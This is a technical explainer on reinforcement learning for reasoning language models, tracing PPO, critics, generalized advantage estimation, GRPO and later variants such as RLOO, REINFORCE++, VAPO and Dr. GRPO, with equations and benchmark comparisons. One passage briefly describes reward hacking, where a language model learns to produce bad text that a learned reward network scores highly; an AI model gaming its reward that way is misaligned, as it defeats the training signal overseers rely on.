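# Refinements of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, from PPO to the variants of GRPO

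## How reinforcement learning trains a language model to reason

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Since 2024, AI developers have used it to make reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps, often at length, before answering. OpenAI introduced o1-preview in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. In *Lecture 5* of his course on training language models from feedback, Lambert treats R1 as the catalyst for the open models that came after it.

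The algorithm behind this training has gone through many versions in a short time. Most are based on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, which is itself based on a formula from 1992. A refinement is one change to the algorithm or its settings, and it typically alters a term in either PPO or the 1992 formula.

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy, the text so far is the state, and each token is an action. Researchers can also treat the whole answer as a single action, since the score usually comes only at the end. The machine-learning writer Wolfe notes in an overview of the field that both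 conventions are common, and some refinements depend on which one a researcher picks.

### One training step

*Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of refinements led by researchers at Alibaba, uses settings meant to match earlier research. At each step, the policy writes 8 answers to each of 128 problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. Each step therefore produces 1,024 rollouts, or complete answers sampled during training.

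Suppose one of the problems is to find the sum of all primes below 20, an example from Lambert. A short program extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the correct answer, 77. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the checker runs the code against tests, such as whether a Fibonacci function returns 55 for the tenth number. Researchers call this a verifiable reward because a fixed rule produces it and no one has to judge the quality of the text.

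If three of the eight rollouts reach 77, the average reward is 3/8. This average is the baseline, and a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the baseline, which is 5/8 for a right answer and −3/8 for a wrong one. The program changes the network's parameters slightly to make the tokens of the right answers more probable in the places where they occurred and the tokens of the wrong answers less probable. It then discards the rollouts, samples new ones from the changed policy, and starts again.

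The signal is crude because every token in a right answer is reinforced equally, including the tokens of a false step that happened to do no harm. The method relies on sound steps appearing more often in right answers than in wrong ones, as they should over many rollouts. This fails when answers are easy to guess. Liu and colleagues removed many problems whose answer was "True" or "False" after finding that models got them right through faulty reasoning.

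Verifiable rewards still have an advantage over the older practice of scoring answers with a second network trained to imitate human judgement. The language model can learn to produce bad text that such a network scores highly, a failure known as reward hacking. Wolfe quotes DeepSeek's developers giving this as a reason for using no learned reward network in R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone. They also wanted to avoid spending resources on retraining one.

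### The policy gradient and the baseline

The aim is to raise the expected reward. The obstacle is that a checker is an ordinary program, with no slope for the training procedure to follow. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a class of algorithms, named REINFORCE, that get round this. Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ produces answer $y$, and $r(y)$ for its reward. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

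$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers that the policy itself produces, so one can estimate it by sampling. Nothing in it requires a derivative of the reward. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which gives the token-by-token form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take as their starting point:

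$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the token chosen at position $t$, $s_t$ is the text before it, and $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the log-probability makes the token more likely. The size of the advantage determines how far to move them, and its sign determines whether to move along the gradient or against it.

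The formula with the advantage has the same expected value as the formula with the raw reward. Take any baseline $b(s)$ that depends on the text so far and not on the token chosen next. Its average contribution to the gradient is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The average of the eight rewards in the example above breaks the condition a little, since it includes the answer's own reward. The only effect is to shrink every advantage to 7/8 of what the average of the other seven would have given.

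A baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimate. For example, a policy with a single logistic parameter might choose between a right answer, with reward 1, and a wrong one, with reward 0, each with probability 1/2. The gradient of the log-probability is then +1/2 for the right answer and −1/2 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, one sample gives an estimate of 1/2 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, which averages 1/4. Subtracting the average reward of 1/2 makes the estimate 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for the right answer and (−1/2) × (−1/2) = 1/4 for the wrong one, so the average stays the same and the noise disappears.

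Subtracting the average reward does not always reduce noise. If the right answer already has a probability of 0.9 in the same toy case, the subtraction makes the estimate eight times as noisy, measured by its standard deviation, because the rare wrong answer then triggers a very large correction. Williams proved that a baseline does not change the direction of the average update, but wrote that his analysis offered no basis for choosing between baselines. *Part 3* of OpenAI's introductory course on deep reinforcement learning presents the reduction in noise as an empirical finding. Stanford's course notes *Policy Gradients* mention that a mathematically optimal constant baseline exists, though the usual choice is the expected reward from the current position. The choice of baseline was therefore open from the start, and several of the refinements since 2024 change how it is made.

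### The PPO objective

The plain policy gradient uses each batch of rollouts for one update and throws it away. That is expensive for language models, because writing long answers takes more computation than learning from them. For Olmo 3, an openly documented reasoning model, Lambert puts the ratio at 5 to 14 times. It would be cheaper to make several updates from one batch, but Schulman and colleagues observed that doing this with the plain formula often changes the policy so much that it ruins it. PPO is their remedy. In the notation for language models, with $q$ for the problem and $o$ for a rollout of $|o|$ tokens, one maximizes

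$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\min\Big(\rho_t(\theta)\,A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}\big(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\big)\,A_t\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}.$$

The fraction $\rho_t$, called the importance ratio, is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the rollout. At the first update the two policies are identical, so the ratio is 1. If a token had probability 0.30 at sampling time and has 0.36 after a few updates, the ratio is 1.2. Multiplying by the ratio corrects for using rollouts from a slightly outdated policy.

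Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability ratio beyond a set range. Schulman and colleagues suggested $\epsilon = 0.2$, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2. If a token has a positive advantage, raising its probability no longer increases the objective once the ratio exceeds 1.2. If the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering its probability once the ratio falls below 0.8. Because the formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, changes in the wrong direction still count in full.

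The advantage $A_t$ comes from a critic, a second network that reads the text up to each token and predicts the reward to come. For language models the critic is usually itself a language model with an extra output for the forecast, and developers train it alongside the policy by comparing its forecasts with the actual rewards. Most implementations combine the forecasts by a rule called generalized advantage estimation:

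$$A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots,\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is the critic's forecast, $r_t$ is the reward at position $t$ (zero until the end, if only the final answer counts), and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, commonly set to 1 for language models. Suppose the forecast stands at 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it. With $\lambda=0$, that token gets an advantage of 0.3, so credit goes to the very place where the answer took a turn for the better, provided the critic is right. With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$ the intermediate forecasts cancel, and the advantage is the final reward minus the forecast at that point. This is noisier but less exposed to the critic's mistakes. Wolfe gives 0.95 as a common setting. Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open reproduction of R1-style training from February 2025, used 1. The critic's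 price is a second large network to store and train, and GRPO, the best-known successor of PPO, does without it.

Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI developed PPO without language models in mind and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It reached language models through research on learning from human preferences. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced the environment's reward with one inferred from people's choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues combined preference learning with PPO in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a reward model on people's choices among four continuations of a text, then used PPO to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to score higher. After training with 5,000 such choices, the model produced continuations that people preferred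 to the original's 86% of the time. OpenAI scaled this approach up to 175 billion parameters with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its developers first trained the model on written demonstrations, then fitted a reward model to human rankings, then ran PPO. Evaluators preferred the result to GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons.

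This line of work also added the KL penalty, which is missing from the objective above. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the reward $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, whereas $\pi_{\text{old}}$ changes with every new batch. On average, the subtracted term equals $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty kept the text coherent and the policy's choices varied, and it kept the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores were meaningful. This last effect matters less with verifiable rewards, because a checker that compares a number with 77 stays reliable when the style of the answer drifts. Lambert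 reports that developers usually set $\beta$ to zero for mathematics, but that the penalty is coming back in long tasks that involve tools.

The evidence for the original PPO has features that recur in the later literature. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The version without clipping or a penalty scored −0.39. Clipping scored 0.76 at 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3, while the best version with a penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74. Having some limit on the update mattered much more than which limit was used. On 49 Atari games, the better algorithm depended on whether the measure favoured fast learning or final performance. PPO won 30 games on average score over all of training, which favours fast learning, but on the last 100 episodes it won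 19 and an older method called ACER won 28.

### How researchers measure the result

The most common benchmark for reasoning models is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. Each year it has 30 new problems, split evenly between two papers. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so answers are easy to check. Researchers identify each year's problems by date, as in AIME 2024.

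The basic score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model gets right with one attempt each. On a test of 30 problems, one lucky answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Models sample tokens at random, so the score varies between attempts. If a model had a 50% chance on every problem, the standard deviation would be about 9 points. Many papers therefore sample 32 answers per problem and report the average share that is correct. This still estimates pass@1, but in the same example it cuts the standard deviation to about 1.6 points. Averaging does not reduce the uncertainty from using so few problems, or the variation between training runs.

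A different measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ answers is right. If a model has written $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With 4 correct answers out of 32, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 70%. The gap between them matters for judging what training achieved. A policy can improve its pass@1 a great deal by producing more reliably the answers that it used to find now and then, while its pass@k hardly moves. Lambert lists it as an open question whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or draws out what they had already learned from text.

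### The refinements in question

Liu and colleagues count hundreds of publications on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025, and the advice in them conflicts. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards among the answers to the same problem, while Dr. GRPO omits that division. GRPO averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, while DAPO averages over all tokens together. Each choice came with a reported improvement, usually on a different model with different training data. The leading closed laboratories publish little about their algorithms, so the evidence comes mainly from academic groups and from companies that release their models' weights.

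One question about any such refinement is how large its gain is after accounting for chance and differences in compute. Another is whether the gains from several refinements add up or overlap when a developer combines them. If newer refinements bring smaller gains than older ones did, researchers may have already found the easy improvements, or there could be another cause.

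## Dropping the critic, from PPO to GRPO

In 2024, researchers at DeepSeek simplified PPO by replacing its critic with the average score of several answers to the same problem. The resulting algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), became the standard starting point for open research on reasoning models, and most later refinements modify it.

### What a critic costs

A critic for a language model is usually about as large as the policy. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) count up to four models in memory during a PPO run: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. The critic takes more memory than the reference and reward models, which are frozen, because training it requires room for gradients and the optimizer's running averages. Verifiable rewards make the reward model unnecessary, and a KL penalty of zero does the same for the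 reference model, leaving only the policy and the critic.

Critics are also hard to train on reasoning. The checker returns one score per answer, and the critic has to learn from it to predict the result at each of several thousand tokens. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, raised this difficulty. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) added that long answers make it worse, because reasoning models often revise what they have written. When the critic judges a false start, the answer looks like it is failing, even if the model corrects the mistake 2,000 tokens later.

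How much harm a poor critic does depends on $\lambda$, the setting in generalized advantage estimation that trades noise against reliance on the critic. With $\gamma=1$ and a single reward $r$ after the last token $T$, collecting the terms of that sum gives

$$A_t=\lambda^{T-t}\,r+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k})-V(s_t).$$

At the common setting of $\lambda=0.95$, the reward has a weight of 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end and almost none for a token 1,000 places before it. The advantage of those earlier tokens comes almost entirely from the critic's forecasts over the next few dozen tokens. At $\lambda=1$, the middle term is zero and the reward counts in full for every token.

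DeepSeek's researchers tried both settings on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, using a model that activates 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95 but came close with $\lambda$ at 1. Ahmadian and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in training on human preferences, where the reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0. Much of the gap between PPO and GRPO in DeepSeek's test therefore came from PPO's default $\lambda$, which works poorly for long answers.

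### The group baseline

At $\lambda=1$ the critic only supplies a baseline, and there are cheaper ways to get one. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers to each problem. If their rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, every token of answer $i$ receives the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of the group is right, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A right answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If 2 answers out of 8 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each token of a right answer gets +1.73 and each token of a wrong answer gets −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. In this example, the two right answers contribute +3.46 and the six wrong ones −3.46. Subtracting the mean replaces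 the critic, while dividing by the standard deviation is a separate choice.

The rest of the objective comes from PPO, with the importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ for token $t$ of answer $i$:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right],$$

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1.$$

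The two probabilities in $D_{i,t}$ are those of the token in question. $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence and is never negative, since $x-\log x\ge 1$ for every positive $x$. GRPO moves the penalty from the reward, where PPO has it, directly into the objective, so it does not affect the advantage. When the penalty is part of the reward, it adds up over an answer, and DeepSeek's researchers suspected that this discourages long answers.

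The group mean is a noisy baseline. If the policy's true success rate on a problem is 25%, the mean of 8 rewards has a standard error of 0.15, compared with 0.11 for 16 rewards and 0.05 for 64. A critic can use what it learned from other problems and earlier training steps, whereas the group mean uses only the current answers to one problem. GRPO also loses the token-level credit assignment that a good critic provides.

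### DeepSeek's results

*DeepSeekMath* started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions. This stage of training used about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. The rewards came from a learned reward model, not a checker. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark, although the questions used in this stage were all related to GSM8K and MATH.

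These gains are over the model before reinforcement learning. The researchers compared GRPO with forms of rejection sampling, which train the model only on its own correct answers, and GRPO did better on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They did not run PPO, so the results do not show whether dropping the critic reduced accuracy. Rewarding each step worked better than rewarding only the outcome, which suggests that assigning credit more finely helped. GRPO also improved majority-vote accuracy across several answers, but not pass@k. They interpreted this to mean that training made the model more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

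DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with GRPO from a far larger model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. Each step used 16 answers to each of 32 problems, and fixed rules rewarded correctness and format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with answers limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that. Pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over 16 answers reached 86.7%. The run showed that GRPO can train a model without a critic even when answers are very long, but there was no PPO run of the same size to compare it with.

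### Other estimators without a critic

Other methods dropped the critic both before and after GRPO. They differ mainly in what they subtract from the reward. In the table, $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and the last column continues the example of 2 right answers out of 8.

| Method | Advantage of answer $i$ | Right / wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| ReMax | $r_i-r_{\text{greedy}}$ | +1 / 0 if the greedy answer is wrong, 0 / −1 if it is right |
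| RLOO | $r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$ | +0.86 / −0.29 |
| GRPO | $(r_i-\text{mean}_{\text{group}})/\text{std}_{\text{group}}$ | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| REINFORCE++ | $(r_i-\text{mean}_{\text{batch}})/\text{std}_{\text{batch}}$ | +1 / −1 if half of the whole batch is right |
| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | $(r_i-\text{mean}_{\text{group}})/\text{std}_{\text{batch}}$ | +0.75 / −0.25, divided by the spread in the batch |
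| Kimi k1.5 | $r_i-\text{mean}_{\text{group}}$ | +0.75 / −0.25 |

ReMax (2023) uses the reward of the greedy answer as its baseline, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). The greedy answer is produced by always taking the most probable token. This baseline does not depend on the sampled answer, so it leaves the average update unchanged. ReMax must generate one extra answer per problem to compute the baseline, and the policy is not trained on that answer.

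REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues adapted to language models, avoids that waste. It uses each answer both as a training example and as part of the baseline for the others. Leaving an answer's own reward out of its baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased, and the resulting advantage differs only by a constant factor from the one computed with the plain group mean. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLOO and GRPO as close relatives that differ mainly in where they apply the KL penalty and whether they use clipping.

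In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) subtracted a KL penalty from each reward and used the average over the whole batch as the baseline. This works with a single answer per problem, so the same number of rollouts can cover more problems. But the baseline no longer reflects difficulty, so a wrong answer to a very hard problem counts against the policy as much as a wrong answer to an easy one. For reasoning tasks, they recommend a second version that subtracts the group mean first and uses the batch only to set the scale.

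Moonshot AI's Kimi Team arrived at nearly the same advantage from a different direction in *Kimi k1.5* (January 2025). They began with the policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. That ideal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$r(y)-\tau\log Z=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They trained the policy to fit this equation by least squares and used the group's mean reward $\bar r$ in place of $\tau\log Z$. Up to a constant factor, each answer $y_j$ then contributes

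$$(r_j-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_j)-\frac{\tau}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j)}\right)^2.$$

The first term is the policy gradient with a group baseline. The second restrains the update in place of clipping.

Hu and colleagues compared four of these methods on general chat, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On a benchmark of hard user requests, GRPO scored 46.8, single-answer REINFORCE++ 46.7, ReMax 45.1 and RLOO 44.6. On this evidence, the choice among them matters little for chat.

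### The case for keeping a critic

Open-Reasoner-Zero showed that plain PPO could be competitive on reasoning. Its developers trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with $\lambda$ at 1 and no KL penalty, and it scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47.0% by applying its R1-Zero method to the same base model, with about ten times as many training steps. A one-point difference means little on a 30-problem test, and the training data differed, but the result counts against the idea that critics inherently fail on long answers. The developers also reported that their critic assigned low values to text that had begun to repeat itself. A single score for the whole answer cannot show where such repetition occurs.

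In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance attributed the critic's frequent failures to two causes. The first is the weight $\lambda^{T-t}$ in the formula above, which keeps the reward from reaching the early part of a long answer. The second is the usual practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so the critic's first forecasts are systematically wrong. In their runs, this distorted the advantages enough to make the policy's answers collapse in length.

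Their remedy, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on answers from the unchanged starting policy and updates the policy only once the critic's predictions are reliable. It also trains the critic with $\lambda=1$, so that the final reward reaches every position at full strength, but computes the policy's advantages with a lower $\lambda$ to limit noise.

VAPO, from the same company in April 2025, keeps both repairs and sets the policy's $\lambda$ according to the length $l$ of the answer, using $\lambda=1-1/(0.05\,l)$. For an answer of 10,000 tokens this gives 0.998, which extends the range of forecasts that matter from about 20 tokens to about 500. Yue, Yuan and colleagues reported that VAPO scored 60.4% on AIME 2024, starting from the Qwen2.5 32B base model. DAPO, ByteDance's critic-free recipe, had reached 50% from the same model. VAPO combines seven changes, some of them borrowed from DAPO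 and at least one, an extra imitation loss on correct answers, unrelated to the critic. The 10-point margin therefore does not isolate the critic's effect, but the result shows that a method with a critic can reach a high score.

If the critic's forecasts are the problem, one can also replace them and still assign credit to single steps, as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues did in *VinePPO* (2024). At the start of each reasoning step, the policy generates several continuations to the end, and their average reward serves as the forecast. The advantage of a step is the change in this average after the step. If 3 of 9 continuations succeed before a step and 6 of 9 after it, the step's advantage is 0.33. The researchers also compared PPO's trained critics against these measured values and found that the critics ranked alternative next steps little better than chance. VinePPO beat PPO on MATH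 and GSM8K, and it reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time despite the extra sampling. The answers in these tests were short. Because the number of continuations grows with the number of steps, answers of 30,000 tokens would require much more compute.

The Kimi Team doubted that step-by-step credit is desirable at all. A critic that works well will penalize a wrong step even if the model later corrects it. The team wanted the model to learn to explore and correct itself, and thought such penalties would discourage this. VinePPO's results count against this worry on short problems. The argument remains reasonable for long answers, where recovery matters most, but it has not been tested directly on them.

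### Comparisons under the same conditions

Few researchers have trained the same model on the same data with and without a critic. Hu and colleagues did so for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. PPO averaged 21.85 across several competition benchmarks, GRPO 22.58, and REINFORCE++ with a group baseline 24.10. Hu and colleagues developed REINFORCE++ and probably knew best how to tune it, so its lead may partly reflect better tuning. They had less of a stake in the comparison between PPO and GRPO, where GRPO led by 0.7 points.

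Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained models on the Countdown Game, a number puzzle, and tested them on general reasoning benchmarks. All three algorithms improved on the base model, and DAPO did best overall once Lian switched off one of its components. Larger groups made GRPO and DAPO more stable and more accurate, as expected, since they make the baseline less noisy. Lian also describes work by Wu and colleagues in which groups of two answers were enough if each batch contained more problems.

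Other researchers have asked how much of GRPO is necessary without the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues had removed clipping from PPO in preference training without noticeable harm, and found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss. They argued that a pre-trained language model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the large updates that PPO guards against are rare. In their tests, plain policy gradients beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. The tests covered summarization and helpful dialogue, where answers are far shorter than those reasoning models write.

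Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, carried the idea over to mathematics. Their variant, RGRA, keeps GRPO's advantages and its KL penalty but removes the importance ratio and clipping:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big\{\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})-\beta\,\nabla_\theta D_{i,t}\Big\}\right].$$

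They trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 GSM8K problems. On five English benchmarks, RGRA averaged 26.5 against GRPO's 25.6 for the smaller Qwen model, 38.3 against 37.3 for the larger one, and 20.2 against 20.1 for a Llama model. One of these benchmarks has only 40 problems, and one extra correct answer there accounts for 0.5 points of the smaller Qwen model's 0.9-point lead. On two Chinese benchmarks, RGRA led by almost 4 points for both Qwen models and trailed by 3.5 for Llama. Removing the ratio and clipping seems to have done no clear harm at this scale.

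DeepSeek's settings make this less surprising. The *DeepSeekMath* run made a single update per batch, so every importance ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. Under that condition, GRPO and RGRA are the same algorithm. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, the researchers set $\epsilon$ to 10, which allows a token's probability to grow elevenfold before clipping starts, though they warned that setting it too high can make training unstable.

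Removing the baseline seemed to do more harm. When Carrino and colleagues trained on raw rewards instead of group advantages, the larger Qwen model scored 30.9, down from 32.8 before training. Setting all negative advantages to zero, so that the model learned only from right answers, lowered the smallest model's score from 19.8 to 17.0. But in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the group mean with a constant 0 or 1 and got pass@1 similar to standard GRPO's on science problems. With a constant of 0, training only reinforces right answers, and with a constant of 1, it only penalizes wrong ones.

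The results disagree partly because the two operations are different. A constant baseline changes only the noise in the update, which a large batch averages out. Zeroing the negative advantages still measures right answers against the group mean, which multiplies the average update by $1-p$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on the problem. If the policy solves a problem 75% of the time, only a quarter of the update remains. This difference does not explain why raw rewards did so badly for Carrino and colleagues, but noise is a plausible cause.

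### What the change bought

Dropping the critic gave a large saving in memory and a smaller one in computation. If training a critic takes as much computation as training the policy, removing it saves between 6% and 14% of the total, going by Lambert's figures for Olmo 3. Dropping the critic also removes decisions that are easy to get wrong, such as the value of $\lambda$ and the critic's starting point. DeepSeek's test on MATH showed how much getting one of them wrong can hurt performance.

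There is little evidence that dropping the critic also improved accuracy. GRPO clearly beat PPO when PPO ran with an unsuitable $\lambda$, but the gap nearly closed once DeepSeek's researchers corrected that setting. VAPO, which has a critic, achieved the highest of the scores from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. GRPO spread because it gave similar results with one less network to store, train and tune.

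## Normalizing by group spread and by answer length

GRPO's objective includes two divisions that are not in the policy gradient. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and it divides the summed token losses of each answer by the answer's length. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (March 2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that the first division gives problems the wrong weights and that the second encourages long wrong answers. They proposed a version without either division, called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right".

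### Weighting problems by difficulty

With $k$ of $G$ answers right, the standard deviation of the rewards is $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. In a group of eight with one right answer, $\sigma$ is 0.33, and dividing by it gives the right answer an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. The absolute values of the advantages add up to 5.3, compared with 8 for a group with four right answers. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4. Dividing by $\sigma$ therefore raises the harder problem's weight from 44% to 66% of the evenly split problem's weight. An easy problem with seven right answers gets the same increase. The evenly split problem has the most weight either way.

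Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what this does to the whole update. Let $u_{\text{right}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ be the average gradients of the log-probability over the right and the wrong answers. Each right answer has an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each wrong one has $-k/(G\sigma)$. Leaving aside clipping and the division by length, the update for one problem is

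$$\frac1G\left[k\cdot\frac{G-k}{G\sigma}\,u_{\text{right}}-(G-k)\cdot\frac{k}{G\sigma}\,u_{\text{wrong}}\right]=\sigma\,\big(u_{\text{right}}-u_{\text{wrong}}\big).$$

Without the division, the factor in front is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ never exceeds 1/2, every update gets smaller, and the updates from lopsided groups shrink the most.

The division also changes what training maximizes. If $p$ is the policy's success rate on a problem, the average update for very large groups is

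$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

GRPO thus raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the training problems, while Dr. GRPO raises the average of $p$, which is accuracy. Bay and Yearick credit this result to earlier work by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Under GRPO's version, an extra percentage point counts about 2.3 times as much near a success rate of 5% or 95% as near 50%.

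Whether this is a bias depends on the goal. Accuracy on the training problems is a natural goal, but developers mostly want a model that solves new and harder problems. Giving extra weight to problems that the policy rarely solves might help with that, but it is harder to justify doing the same for problems that it almost always solves.

In practice, dividing by the group's spread shifts weight toward very easy and very hard problems only modestly. Bay and Yearick used 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the limit of very large groups, problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% receive 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%. Small groups on such problems often contain only right or only wrong answers, in which case they contribute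 nothing with or without the division.

In the same simulation, the quarter of problems that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But each simulated problem had its own single parameter, so learning one problem could not interfere with learning another, although it can in a language model. The division also made the steps larger at the same learning rate, because $\sigma$ is at least twice $\sigma^2$.

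### The division as an adaptive step size

Step size complicates any comparison of the two rules. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2025, notes that dropping the division makes advantages nearly three times smaller in a group of eight with one right answer, and about ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128. A researcher who removes the division but keeps the same learning rate might therefore be testing the effect of smaller updates.

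The usual optimizer, AdamW, removes much of this effect. It scales each parameter's update by the recent size of that parameter's gradients, so multiplying every gradient by the same constant changes almost nothing. Dividing by $\sigma$ still changes the weight of one problem relative to another. As Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, $1/\sigma$ lies between 2 and 3 for any group of eight with both right and wrong answers. The division can therefore change the relative weight of two problems by a factor of at most 1.5.

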